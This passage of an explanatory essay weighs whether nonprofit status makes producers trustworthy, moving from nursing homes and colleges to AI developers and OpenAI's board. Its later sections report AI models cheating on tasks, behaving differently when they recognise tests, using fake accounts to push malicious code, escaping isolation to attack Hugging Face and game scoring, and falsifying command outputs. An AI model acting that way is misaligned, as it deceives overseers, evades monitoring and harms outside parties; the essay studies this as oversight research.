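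The lotteries cover only schools popular enough to need them, and they don't show how for-profit operators compare with nonprofit ones. Still, the result suggests that a company can run a school for profit without shortchanging its pupils. These schools may differ from career colleges partly because the state tests their pupils every year and publishes each school's results.

### Nonprofit universities that misled students

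Some for-profit colleges have converted to nonprofit status, but long-established nonprofits have misled students too. In 2022, Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia University, challenged the figures Columbia had sent to the magazine *U.S. News* for its college rankings. Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Thaddeus estimated from the university's own class listings that the share was between 63% and 67%. Columbia later admitted errors in its data, and its rank fell from 2nd to 18th.

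Columbia had no shareholders to gain from its ranking, but a high rank brings applicants, donors and prestige, which administrators can enjoy without breaking the rule against paying out profits. Finding the error took a professor with the time and skill to count the classes, and applicants had little chance of spotting it themselves.

The University of Southern California, another nonprofit, left much of the recruiting for its online master's degree in social work to a for-profit company called 2U. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that 2U received about 60% of the tuition in return for finding students and supporting the program. The degree cost $115,000. Recent graduates with federal loans had borrowed a median of $112,000, and half were earning $52,000 or less two years later.

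Federal law forbids colleges to pay recruiters for each student they sign up, but 2011 guidance let a company that recruited students take a share of tuition if it also provided other services. The ban on nonprofits paying out profits didn't prevent the deal either, because it applies to the people who control a nonprofit, and 2U was a contractor. A student who trusted the university because nobody there could profit from her tuition might have been talking to a recruiter for 2U, which would keep more than half of it.

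## Can a low-quality producer copy the nonprofit form?

The University of Southern California was a nonprofit long before it hired 2U, so it can't have chosen the form to sell an online degree. It is harder to be sure why a new college or nursing home chose the form. If families pay more for care from a nonprofit, someone who cares little about residents also has a reason to start one. The form could then improve care in every home that adopts it without helping families tell good homes from bad ones.

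### A founder who barely cares

The nonprofit founder in the earlier example valued each unit of quality at b = 1 and a dollar of surplus at d = 0.5. She provided a quality of 2, and families paid her 6. Suppose a second founder has b = 0.1. As a nonprofit, she would provide a quality of only 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Families can't see the difference, and if they trust nonprofits in general, they pay her 6 as well.

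| | For-profit known for what it is | Nonprofit at the trusted price |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Price families pay | 0.3 | 6 |
| Cost of providing the quality | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Surplus | 0.295 | 5.98 |
| What the surplus is worth to her | 0.295 | 2.99 |
| What the quality is worth to her | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Founder's payoff | 0.305 | 3.01 |

A founder who cares little about quality is about ten times better off if she copies the nonprofit form. Her for-profit price is low on the assumption that families know how little she cares. They could work this out because founders who care more do better as nonprofits, so anyone who stays for-profit probably cares little.

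Families might eventually hear that some nonprofits are bad, without knowing which. If half of them are like the careless founder's, average quality is 1.1 and families will pay only 3.3. She still gets 1.66, far more than she would as a for-profit. The more caring founder's payoff drops from 4 to 2.65, but she would do worse as a for-profit, because families would take her for a careless founder and pay her 0.3. So both remain nonprofits, and families can't use the form as a signal of which founder is more caring. In this example, the form still works as a commitment, because each founder provides twice the quality she would have provided as a for-profit.

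### When the signal survives

Hirth (1999), in *Consumer information and competition between nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes*, includes in his model "for-profits in disguise", firms that want profits and take nonprofit status because people trust nonprofits. He showed that the status can still be a credible signal under certain conditions, most importantly that the law makes it hard for a disguised firm to take its profits out.

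The two founders illustrate why enforcement matters. Suppose either could open a restaurant instead, which would be worth 3.5 to her. The caring founder would still choose the nonprofit home, which is worth 4 to her, but the careless one would choose the restaurant, because the home is worth only 3.01 to her. Families can then trust the nonprofit form again, because only the caring founder uses it.

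But suppose the careless founder also owns the home's building and overcharges it by 4 in rent. She receives that money in cash, so she gets its full value, and her payoff from the home rises to 5.01. She gives up the restaurant and opens the nonprofit home, where residents still get a quality of 0.2. If a regulator stopped the rent payments, she would go back to the restaurant. But if she had no restaurant to go back to, she would keep the home and legally spend the surplus on long vacations and a nice office.

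Hirth also found that nonprofits can raise quality in for-profit homes, possibly because families who can't judge care choose nonprofits, leaving the for-profits with customers who can. Grabowski and Hirth (2003), in *Competitive Spillovers across Nonprofit and Profit Nursing Homes*, found that a larger nonprofit share in a local market did improve care in for-profit homes and overall. They used a statistical method meant to rule out the possibility that nonprofits do well where care is already good. The finding is consistent with families using the form as a signal, but a higher local standard could have the same effect even if no family pays attention to legal form.

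### Ways around the bar on profits

The most obvious way to take money out of a nonprofit is a high salary. The law allows reasonable pay, judged by what similar jobs pay elsewhere, so a manager's salary need not be modest. Still, nursing home managers don't seem to take much money out this way. *Managers' Compensation in a Mixed Ownership Industry* reports average pay, adjusted for inflation, of $67,096 at nonprofit homes and $70,278 at for-profit ones. About 18% of the for-profit managers were also owners, who could take profits on top of their pay. A few nonprofit managers may be paid far more than the average, but these figures give no sign that nonprofits routinely pay out their profits as salaries.

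Overpayment through rent and service contracts is harder to spot than a large salary. The payments that hid most of the profits of Illinois nursing homes appeared in the accounts as ordinary costs. An outsider would have to know what the building or the management work was worth to tell whether a home had overpaid.

Some owners of for-profit colleges have found a way to be paid for giving up ownership. The Center for American Progress's *Perils in the Provision of Trust Goods* (2014) points out that a nonprofit college has no owners who can sell stock for personal gain. But the owner of a for-profit college can sell it to a nonprofit, possibly one he set up. If the nonprofit can't afford the price, he can lend it the money. He may also keep the campus and rent it to the college, or stay on as its president.

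Suppose the college is worth $50 million and the nonprofit agrees to pay $80 million, borrowing all of it from him at 6% interest. It owes him $4.8 million a year in interest, compared with $3 million at a fair price, and eventually has to repay an extra $30 million. Much of that money will come from tuition. The college can also advertise itself as a nonprofit, and the 90% limit on revenue from federal aid no longer applies to it.

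In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, identified 59 conversions of for-profit colleges to nonprofits between January 2011 and August 2020. In about a third of them, former owners or other officials were on both sides of the deal, for example because they had created the organization that bought the college. That doesn't prove they cheated, and keeping an experienced president can be good for a college. But the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which grants tax exemptions, did not always check whether they had. It received 11 applications that disclosed insiders' involvement, and approved two of them without information such as the planned price or an appraisal of the college.

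### Who enforces the bar

The IRS and state attorneys general both enforce the bar on distributing profits. An attorney general can sue to recover money that insiders have taken. The IRS can revoke a charity's tax exemption, or make an insider return an excessive payment and pay a 25% tax on it.

Attorneys general and the IRS have little reason to look closely at how nonprofits spend their money. An attorney general's voters are unlikely to notice whether a nursing home overpays its landlord. The residents this hurts may not know anything is wrong, so few complain. Customers themselves usually can't sue over the misuse of a nonprofit's money. The IRS exists mainly to collect taxes, and auditing organizations that owe little tax brings in little money.

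According to the GAO, the IRS examined about 0.7% of charitable organizations in 2013. If it had picked them at random, a manager who took $100,000 too much that year would have expected to lose only about $875, even if every audit found the excess and she had to repay it with the 25% tax. The IRS doesn't choose at random, so a flagrant case carries a higher risk. A cautious manager can lower her risk by commissioning an appraisal that makes the rent look reasonable.

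Punishment can also hurt the wrong people. If the IRS revokes a home's exemption, the home must pay taxes with money it could have spent on residents, while the manager may already have left. Neither authority can do much about a manager who takes nothing improper but doesn't care whether the night shift is fully staffed.

### Do customers look at the form?

A careless founder gains from copying the form only if customers notice it and pay more, or at least choose her home over another. Malani and David (2008) reasoned in *Does Nonprofit Status Signal Quality?* that nonprofits would advertise their status if it attracted customers, since adding a line to a website costs almost nothing. They surveyed over 2,800 hospitals, nursing homes and child care centers, checking telephone directory listings for all three and websites for hospitals and nursing homes. The table covers the nonprofits in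 their sample, and its rows on religion include only those with a religious affiliation.

| What nonprofits mention | Hospitals | Nursing homes | Child care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit status on the home page | 18% | 26% | – |
| Nonprofit status anywhere on the website | 61% | 65% | – |
| Nonprofit status in the directory | 2.5% | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Religious affiliation anywhere on the website | 72% | 86% | – |
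| Religious affiliation in the directory | 100% | 26% | 56% |

Most nonprofits mentioned their status somewhere online, but few did so prominently. They were much more eager to advertise religion. Among accredited child care centers, including for-profit ones, 77% mentioned their accreditation in their directory listing. Malani and David also interviewed three hospital marketing directors, who all said they would include nonprofit status in an advertisement because customers viewed it favorably, but none knew whether their current directory listings mentioned it.

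A hospital's religious affiliation could already signal that it is a nonprofit, because nearly all religious hospitals are. In a national database, only two of 757 were for-profit. Consistent with this, religious hospitals were about 10 percentage points less likely than others to mention nonprofit status anywhere on their websites. But only 17% of the hospitals in the sample were religious, so religious affiliation can't explain why most of the other hospitals left nonprofit status off their home pages.

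Doctors may already know which hospitals are nonprofits and advise their patients accordingly. Some patients may also take nonprofit status as a sign of inefficiency. Malani and David describe a review of surveys from 1985 to 2000, in which about two-thirds of people considered nonprofit hospitals more trustworthy, but a majority thought for-profits gave better care. A third couldn't give a coherent definition of a nonprofit. A hospital might reasonably choose not to advertise its status if doing so would lose as many patients as it gained.

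Many customers may not know whether the organization they use is a nonprofit. In a 1993 survey of parents with children in nonprofit day care, 56% correctly said the center was a nonprofit, and 14% said this had been important in their choice. After a series of scandals at the for-profit hospital chain Columbia/HCA, 30% of people in a poll thought the chain was a nonprofit, and 12% knew it was for-profit.

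If families ignore the form, they won't pay the trusted price of 6, and a careless founder has little reason to copy the nonprofit form except for the tax exemption. Malani and David cite a 2000 study by Tomas Philipson that found no significant difference between nonprofit and for-profit nursing home prices. Government programs set many of those prices, however, so families may have had no way to pay more for a nonprofit they trusted. Malani and David also point out that the residents without visitors in Chou's results didn't seem to seek out nonprofits, even though they stood to gain most from them.

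People who pay attention to ownership may draw the opposite conclusion from the one Hansmann expected. In *Does Ownership Matter in the Selection of Service Providers?*, Ben-Ner, Hamann and Ren (2018) surveyed nursing homes, residents and families. Customers who considered ownership in their search were more likely to choose for-profit homes. Customers who ended up in nonprofit homes tended to be better educated, search in more depth and care less about the lobby.

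Perhaps some of these families associated profit with good service, as the people in the hospital surveys did. Others may have wanted a nonprofit but found it full, since nonprofit homes in the study of managers' pay filled 91% of their beds, compared with 87% at for-profits. The result for careful searchers is less encouraging for the signaling theory, because they may have reached nonprofits by judging the care itself, which would mean they had less need of a signal. Families who find care hardest to judge would benefit most from a reliable signal, but they may be judging homes by their lobbies instead.

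*Proprietary, Nonprofit, and Governmental Organization Behavior in Markets with Asymmetric Information* found that nursing home consumers in Wisconsin acted as if nonprofits were more trustworthy, but that the homes' behavior suggested the for-profits deserved more trust. One would expect this result if careless founders had copied a trusted form. However, the evidence comes from a single state, and most research on nursing home care points the other way.

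### When families learn more

If a nursing home uses nonprofit status to hide low quality, better information should expose it. Jones, Propper and Smith (2017) tested this in *Wolves in sheep's clothing* by studying what happened when the public suddenly got more information about American nursing homes. The nonprofit share of homes fell, partly because some nonprofits closed and partly because others changed their legal form. The lowest-quality nonprofits were the most likely to leave the sector.

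The founder example predicts both results. Once families can see quality, the careless founder's payoff as a nonprofit falls from 3.01 to 0.31, so she will close if she has a better alternative. The caring founder no longer needs the nonprofit form to reassure anyone and would do better as a for-profit, as in the earlier example with an inspector. We should therefore expect some good homes to become for-profits too, so a drop in the nonprofit share does not by itself show that the nonprofits were bad.

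A home can also give poor care because it is short of money. A struggling nonprofit might close after bad publicity even if its managers cared a great deal, and that would produce much the same pattern of exits that Jones and colleagues found. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know whether the homes that closed had been spending their money on something other than residents.

Home health agencies provide some evidence that nonprofits and for-profits have different aims. *Ownership and Exit Behavior* studied a change in the law that sharply reduced the number of visits per patient that agencies could charge for. If the two kinds of agency had the same aims, they should have left the market at similar rates, but the for-profits left at a higher rate. Some nonprofits may have stayed because they cared about their patients, but others may have stayed because they paid less tax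 or had donors to cover their losses.

### The case that the form can't be a signal

In spring 2026, the *American Business Law Journal* published *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory*, which rejects Hansmann's argument at almost every step. It first objects to his comparison of what a nonprofit manager and a for-profit owner each gain from cheating. Each will do whatever is best for herself, and providing poor care saves effort as well as money, so a nonprofit manager who can't pocket the money still gains by working less.

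The founder example partly supports this objection. In it, the whole cost of quality is money, so the nonprofit founder discounts it by half. If half of the cost were her own time and effort, which she counts in full under either form, her quality would be about 1.33 instead of 2. If all of it were her own effort, quality would be 1, the same as in a for-profit. The objection is therefore strong for a small nursery whose director does much of the work, and weaker for a large nursing home, where most of the cost of good care is other people's wages.

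The article next argues that competition drives quality down. Families can compare homes' prices but not the quality of their care, so a home that spends more on care can't charge more for it. Prices fall until nonprofits and for-profits alike can afford only the lowest quality. This doesn't happen in the founder example, because families work out that a nonprofit has less reason to skimp, and they pay more for its care. The surveys suggest that few families reason this way, which supports the article's argument.

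The nursing home evidence supports the article's prediction less. If both forms provided only the lowest quality, the nonprofits' advantage in staffing and the lower hospitalization rates in the distance studies would be hard to explain. This may be because nursing homes are an unusual market. In the study of managers' pay, Medicaid covered about two-thirds of residents at for-profit homes and 58% at nonprofits, at rates set by the government. Competition can't easily push those rates down, and inspectors set a minimum standard. The prediction might be more accurate in markets where customers pay for themselves and nobody inspects.

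It also allows that nonprofits sometimes deserve trust. A nonprofit that pursues its purpose has to give away some of its resources, and customers can rely on it in those transactions. But they usually can't tell which transactions these are. A patient at a nonprofit hospital doesn't know whether the hospital is subsidizing her care or using her payment to subsidize someone else's.

Its last objection is that nonprofit status can cost bad producers less than good ones, the reverse of what a signal requires. A badly run producer makes little profit, so it gives up little by promising not to pay any out. In the example, a wasteful founder who turned her 6 of revenue into a surplus of only 1 would lose 0.5 by being a nonprofit, while the caring founder loses 2. A careless founder who is good at cutting costs loses 2.99, the most of the three.

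## Does AI safety meet the conditions under which the form helps?

The founder of a nursing home can easily find out how many aides worked last night. When an AI developer calls its new model safe, it is partly reporting facts of this kind and partly making a prediction, which it may get wrong in good faith. Its statement usually combines four claims, and outsiders can check some of them much better than others.

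| Claim | What outsiders can check today | Access they need | Can legal form make it more believable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model behaved in tests | Much of it, by running similar tests | The model, before release if the result is to affect the release | Hardly, since they can check directly |
| How it will behave in real use | Some of it, mainly for ordinary chat | Records of real use and of the model's reasoning | No, if the developer doesn't know either |
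| What the company does internally, such as its testing effort, security and use of unreleased models | Whatever the company lets them see | Staff, internal systems and logs | Yes |
| What the company will do later, when caution is expensive | Its published promises, and who has the power to break them | Charters, contracts and voting rights | Yes |

### Tests that models recognize

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took only a couple of days to test Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model.

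Outside evaluators need the developer's permission to test a model before its release. Several companies have given it voluntarily, according to Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems. Evaluators are also short of time and computing power, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Sometimes they have to accept some of the company's claims without verifying them. When METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, evaluated GPT-5, it relied partly on OpenAI's replies to a checklist (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025).

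A model may also do well on a test only because it recognized the test. In one of peralice's tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. With the same line, the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative.

Anthropic has looked for the same awareness in another recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, using tools that read some of its internal states. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that Anthropic reported that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice in 43% of test transcripts, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

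Safety tests could make a model look either safer or less safe than it is in real work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' conduct in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and correct and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. So a reader can't correct a developer's scores simply by lowering them all a little.

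The developer may not know how to correct them either. During a British government test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have detected that they were being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that developers can't yet guarantee that their agents will always behave as intended. In the accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than expected.

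Developers have private records of how people use their models, evidence that outsiders generally lack. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a public substitute for such records at OpenAI. They took about 100,000 conversations that users had agreed to share in 2023 and 2024, had newer models write new final replies, and compared the failure rates with those in OpenAI's records. The rates from the public data were off by a factor of 3.6 on average. For the failures most closely tied to agents, such as misreporting whether a job is finished, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

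Rare failures are even harder to detect. A sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including a failure that happens three times in 100,000, but only about a 1% chance of including one that happens once in ten million.

A nonprofit developer would face the same uncertainty. The founder in the earlier model chose a level of quality and got it, whereas an AI developer chooses how hard to look for problems and may still miss them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that even full access to an AI model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and training logs does not remove this uncertainty once the model adjusts its behavior to the test. A developer's legal form might give it more reason to keep looking, or to publish an unwelcome result, but the result could still be wrong.

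### What METR learned inside OpenAI

Claims about a company's internal conduct are more like claims about a night shift, because the company can learn the facts. Outsiders usually need inside access to see them. When METR (2026) reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it warned that further training might only teach models to evade the company's monitoring, and said that checking for this required deep access to internal systems.

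The following month, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The people in charge of a company can be unaware even of its internal conduct. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know its agents were doing this, and according to The Decoder, the company took a week or more after the agents first misbehaved to work out that its own models were responsible.

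Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned, and on more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. In at least 96 of the records, agents also falsified the output of some of their own commands, apparently as small trials. Nobody could have learned any of this by testing OpenAI's products from outside.

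OpenAI decided how much the investigators could look at. It set the 
period they would cover, ending on July 13, although agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behavior arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators couldn't run the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

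METR gives OpenAI credit for providing more access when asked. The original plan was for two days and about 285 records, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 records chosen by a simpler and broader rule. The investigators then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. If OpenAI had withheld the records of many of the agents involved, this check would probably have exposed it.

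OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information from the published report. METR said the report noted any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing. It stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of its judgment calls in drafting and editing. A nursing home inspector who needed the owner's invitation for the next visit would be in a similar position.

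The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. METR noticed no deliberate deception in the analysis but wasn't confident that it would have noticed any.

Other companies have also given METR access. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a study done in close collaboration with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. The study concluded that models at all four had the means, motive and opportunity to start small operations of their own without permission. METR also lists an October 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Outsiders can therefore check a good deal of a developer's internal conduct if the developer agrees. A legal form that reduced what executives gain from hiding bad news might make them agree more often, though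 they would still have their reputations to protect.

### Why an AI developer is not like a nursing home

A daughter who pays for her mother's night care wants that care to be good, so she may pay more to a home she trusts. But most of the people a dangerous AI system could harm are not its customers. Hugging Face, for example, was not the customer for OpenAI's test. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) calls AI safety "one giant negative externality", meaning a cost that falls on people outside the transaction.

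In the founder's model, she has less reason to choose a nonprofit when customers don't pay for safety. Suppose they pay her 10 for a product that they can judge and nothing for its safety toward others. Safety costs her what quality did before, and she again values each unit of it at 1 and a nonprofit's dollar at 50 cents. The nonprofit form still doubles the safety she provides, from 1 to 2, but her payoff is only 6, compared with 10.5 in a for-profit. In the nursing home, families made up the difference by paying a higher price. Since nobody does that here, she will choose the nonprofit only if the product earns her less than 1, unless a donor or a law gives her another reason.

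Some businesses pay extra for an agent that won't delete their files, but they can see whether it has deleted any. They have much less reason to pay for precautions against a disaster that would mostly hit other people.

Nursing homes also build up a record of deaths large enough for researchers to eventually find out which owners do worse. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would remove the feedback that let other industries learn from their accidents. Incidents like the one in July provide a record only of the failures that somebody noticed.

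AI developers also need more money than nonprofit homes do. A home can grow slowly on fees and loans, but AI development is so expensive that a developer without shareholders would be at a big disadvantage, McDonnell and Rozenshtein think. OpenAI turned to investors after donations fell short. Developers also pay staff partly in shares, and an engineer with shares values a dollar of profit at close to a dollar, even if a nonprofit sits above her in the company's structure.

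Even without investors or shares, a developer's leaders might want to win a race, become famous or see whether an idea works. McDonnell and Rozenshtein borrow J. Robert Oppenheimer's phrase "technical sweetness" for the attraction of cutting-edge work, which they think affects even engineers who worry about AI and don't care much about money. Columbia University, which has no shareholders, misreported its class sizes. In the model of the founder, the bar works only by making money less valuable to her. If the real drawback of more testing is that a rival gets there first, and she minds that equally under either form, she provides a safety of 1 in both.

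Competition also limits what one careful developer can achieve. Nonprofit hospitals with many for-profit neighbors billed Medicare almost as aggressively as those neighbors did. McDonnell and Rozenshtein expect competition to put similar pressure on AI developers, and they add that one company's caution does little good if its competitors race ahead.

One part of the comparison favors the form. Nonprofit hospitals behaved better than for-profits mainly where Medicare couldn't see what it was paying for, and outsiders see very little of what happens inside an AI developer. A developer could easily cut corners unnoticed, so one with less to gain from cutting them would be worth having. But the market gives founders little reason to create one.

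### Nuclear plants under new owners

Nuclear power is closer to AI in two of these respects. An accident could hurt many people who never dealt with the plant's owner, and the worst accidents are too rare to show which owners are careless. If a stronger profit motive makes companies neglect such risks, that neglect should have shown up when American electricity markets were restructured and price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies.

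In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others, using measures such as fires and workers' radiation exposure. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

The new owners had a commercial reason to be careful, because they earned money by selling electricity and a safety problem can shut a reactor down for months. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps inspectors at the plants and can order a reactor to close, so neglect is expensive even without an accident. The inspectors were present under both kinds of owner, so Hausman's comparison can't show how much of the result was due to them.

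Most of the utilities that sold reactors also had shareholders, so the sales strengthened an existing profit motive, much as the private equity purchases of nursing homes did. They don't show what a bar on distributing profits would have done. Fires and radiation doses are also only rough indicators of the chance of a meltdown. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a stronger profit motive necessarily makes a hazardous business more dangerous.

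An AI developer has weaker reasons to be careful. It may lose customers after a visible failure, but it loses nothing by skipping a test if no harm follows, and it has considerable control over which outsiders can inspect it. McDonnell and Rozenshtein worry that unusual corporate structures will lull regulators into overseeing AI less. Nuclear power suggests that accepting such structures in place of some oversight would be a mistake, because owners with a strong profit motive ran reactors safely while inspectors were watching.

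### Who can stop a release

The case for legal form is strongest for claims about what a company will do later. Stelling and colleagues examined the safety policies of 12 AI companies, which describe how each would handle catastrophic risks. Measured against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, the policies scored between 8% and 34%. Most say the company "may consider" steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate", and it is unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Several companies judge their risks relative to competitors', so they could all lower their standards together. Some have already weakened their commitments without clear justification.

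A company's legal structure can determine who can veto a model's release. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $1 billion. After every available test, there is still a 5% chance that it will do $40 billion of damage, and the developer would have to pay only $2 billion of that. Directors who answer to investors would expect the damage to cost the company $100 million and would release the model. Directors who count everyone's losses would expect $2 billion of damage and would probably wait, even though they know no more about the model than the first group.

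McDonnell and Rozenshtein prefer structures that change who chooses the directors over structures that only broaden the directors' duties, because a company can use a stated purpose as a pretext. They describe research on foundation-owned companies, mostly in northern Europe, that offers some support for this preference. These companies generally perform as well financially as ordinary ones and often take somewhat less risk. But these are mainly business risks, such as borrowing too much, so the findings may have little bearing on how a company decides whether to release an AI model.

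Companies sometimes hold back a model without an independent board forcing them to. OpenAI paused its internal use of a new model after several incidents and rebuilt the safeguards before using it again. This is some evidence that its managers will act on a warning, but weaker evidence that they would do so with a major product launch at stake, when an outside veto would matter most.

Directors can use a veto only if they hear about a problem in time. In July, no board could have halted an attack that OpenAI's own staff hadn't noticed. Directors also need people who can explain the test results to them and who don't depend on the executives eager to release the model. And they have to be able to enforce an unpopular decision. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within a week.

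## What did nonprofit control bind OpenAI to?

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 sat on the board of a charity. No investor could vote them out, and their legal duty was to the charity's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* describes the three structures OpenAI has had since its founding.

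| | 2015 to 2019 | 2019 to 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Nonprofit | Nonprofit that controls a "capped-profit" company | Nonprofit (the OpenAI Foundation) that controls a public benefit corporation |
| Who may receive the profits | Nobody who controls it | Investors and staff up to a cap, then the nonprofit | All shareholders, including the Foundation, without a cap |
| Who chooses the directors | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board | The Foundation's board |
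| What duty the directors owe | To the mission | To the mission, ahead of profit | To the mission alone on safety and security, and otherwise a balance with shareholders' interests |
| OpenAI's reason | To do research without a duty to make money | To pay for computing and staff | To raise more capital by selling ordinary shares |

OpenAI at first relied on donations, like Oxfam, rather than on fees from customers, like a nursing home. Its early supporters pledged $1 billion, and the people it hoped to benefit paid nothing. Hansmann thought the nonprofit form was most useful in such cases, but OpenAI stopped relying on donations alone when it needed more money than donors would give.

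### A cap on returns

In 2019, OpenAI set up a company that could sell shares to investors and give them to employees, but it capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Later caps were reportedly lower. Weiss cites a rumor that Microsoft's was 20 times its first $1 billion investment.

Unlike a ban on paying out profits, a profit cap doesn't make an extra dollar of profit worth less to an investor until she reaches the cap. An investor who has received $10 million out of a possible $1 billion still values the next dollar in full, and has as much reason as any other shareholder to want a new model released early. The caps would have mattered mainly if OpenAI had become extraordinarily rich, since they would then have determined who got the money.

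Weiss has two further doubts about caps. Microsoft could benefit from OpenAI in ways the cap didn't limit, such as early access to its technology. And owners close to the cap gain little if the company becomes more valuable later, so they may oppose precautions that cost money now and pay off in ten years. But they would also gain little from a reckless gamble, and it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

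The nonprofit's control was a stronger protection. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign whose organizers include a former OpenAI employee, noted that the nonprofit wholly owned the entity that managed the company. The company's operating agreement also put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Microsoft's license to use OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and a majority of the nonprofit's directors held no shares in OpenAI. Formally, the board could refuse to release a profitable model without justifying the loss to investors.

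### The board dismisses Altman

When the board dismissed Altman, neither Microsoft nor the staff had a vote that could overrule it. One former director later said the dismissal was meant to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) reports that large numbers of employees then threatened to resign, and that Microsoft promised jobs to all of them. OpenAI also ran on Microsoft's servers, and Altman had told an interviewer that losing them would effectively paralyze its work. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

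The staff had a lot of money at stake. After the dismissal, outside investors began pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing the shares at zero. Employees eventually sold some in February 2024, at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Ignoring any new shares issued in between, a holding worth $1 million at the earlier valuation would have sold for about $2.8 million.

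Money may not fully explain the employees' revolt. They may have trusted Altman or thought the board had treated him unfairly, and people on fixed salaries might have revolted too. Some staff might have sided with the board if the dispute had been over a dangerous model. Still, the directors lost despite having complete legal control.

The directors could legally have refused to reinstate Altman. But if the staff had carried out their threat, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with hardly any employees, while the same people did similar work at Microsoft under an ordinary board. Weiss argues that even directors whose interests match the public's may yield to pressure if the alternative is to watch the company fail. By then, bringing Altman back may have been the best thing the directors could do for the mission. If so, their power to dismiss a chief executive was much weaker than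 it had seemed.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to abandon their social commitments. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 because it spends money to keep a river clean, and a bidder who would pollute the river offers $110. A shareholder with 50 shares might prefer the clean river, but her shares hardly affect whether the bid succeeds, so she takes the extra $500. Directors who want to keep control of the company may start polluting before any bidder appears.

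OpenAI had no scattered public shareholders, and a bidder couldn't buy the nonprofit's control. *Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI had therefore protected itself against shareholders and bidders, but that the pressure came from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and whom the company can't easily replace. Their leverage went beyond a shareholder's ability to sell shares, because unhappy engineers could take their skills to a rival and Microsoft could withhold computing power. OpenAI had given both a share of future profits because, like most startups, it couldn't afford to pay entirely in cash.

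*Amoral Drift* concedes that its account of November 2023 is speculative, but it identifies a gap in the case for nonprofit control. In the earlier model, the founder makes every decision herself, so making money less valuable to her is enough to change those decisions. OpenAI's independent directors had no shares in the company, but they couldn't run it without people who did.

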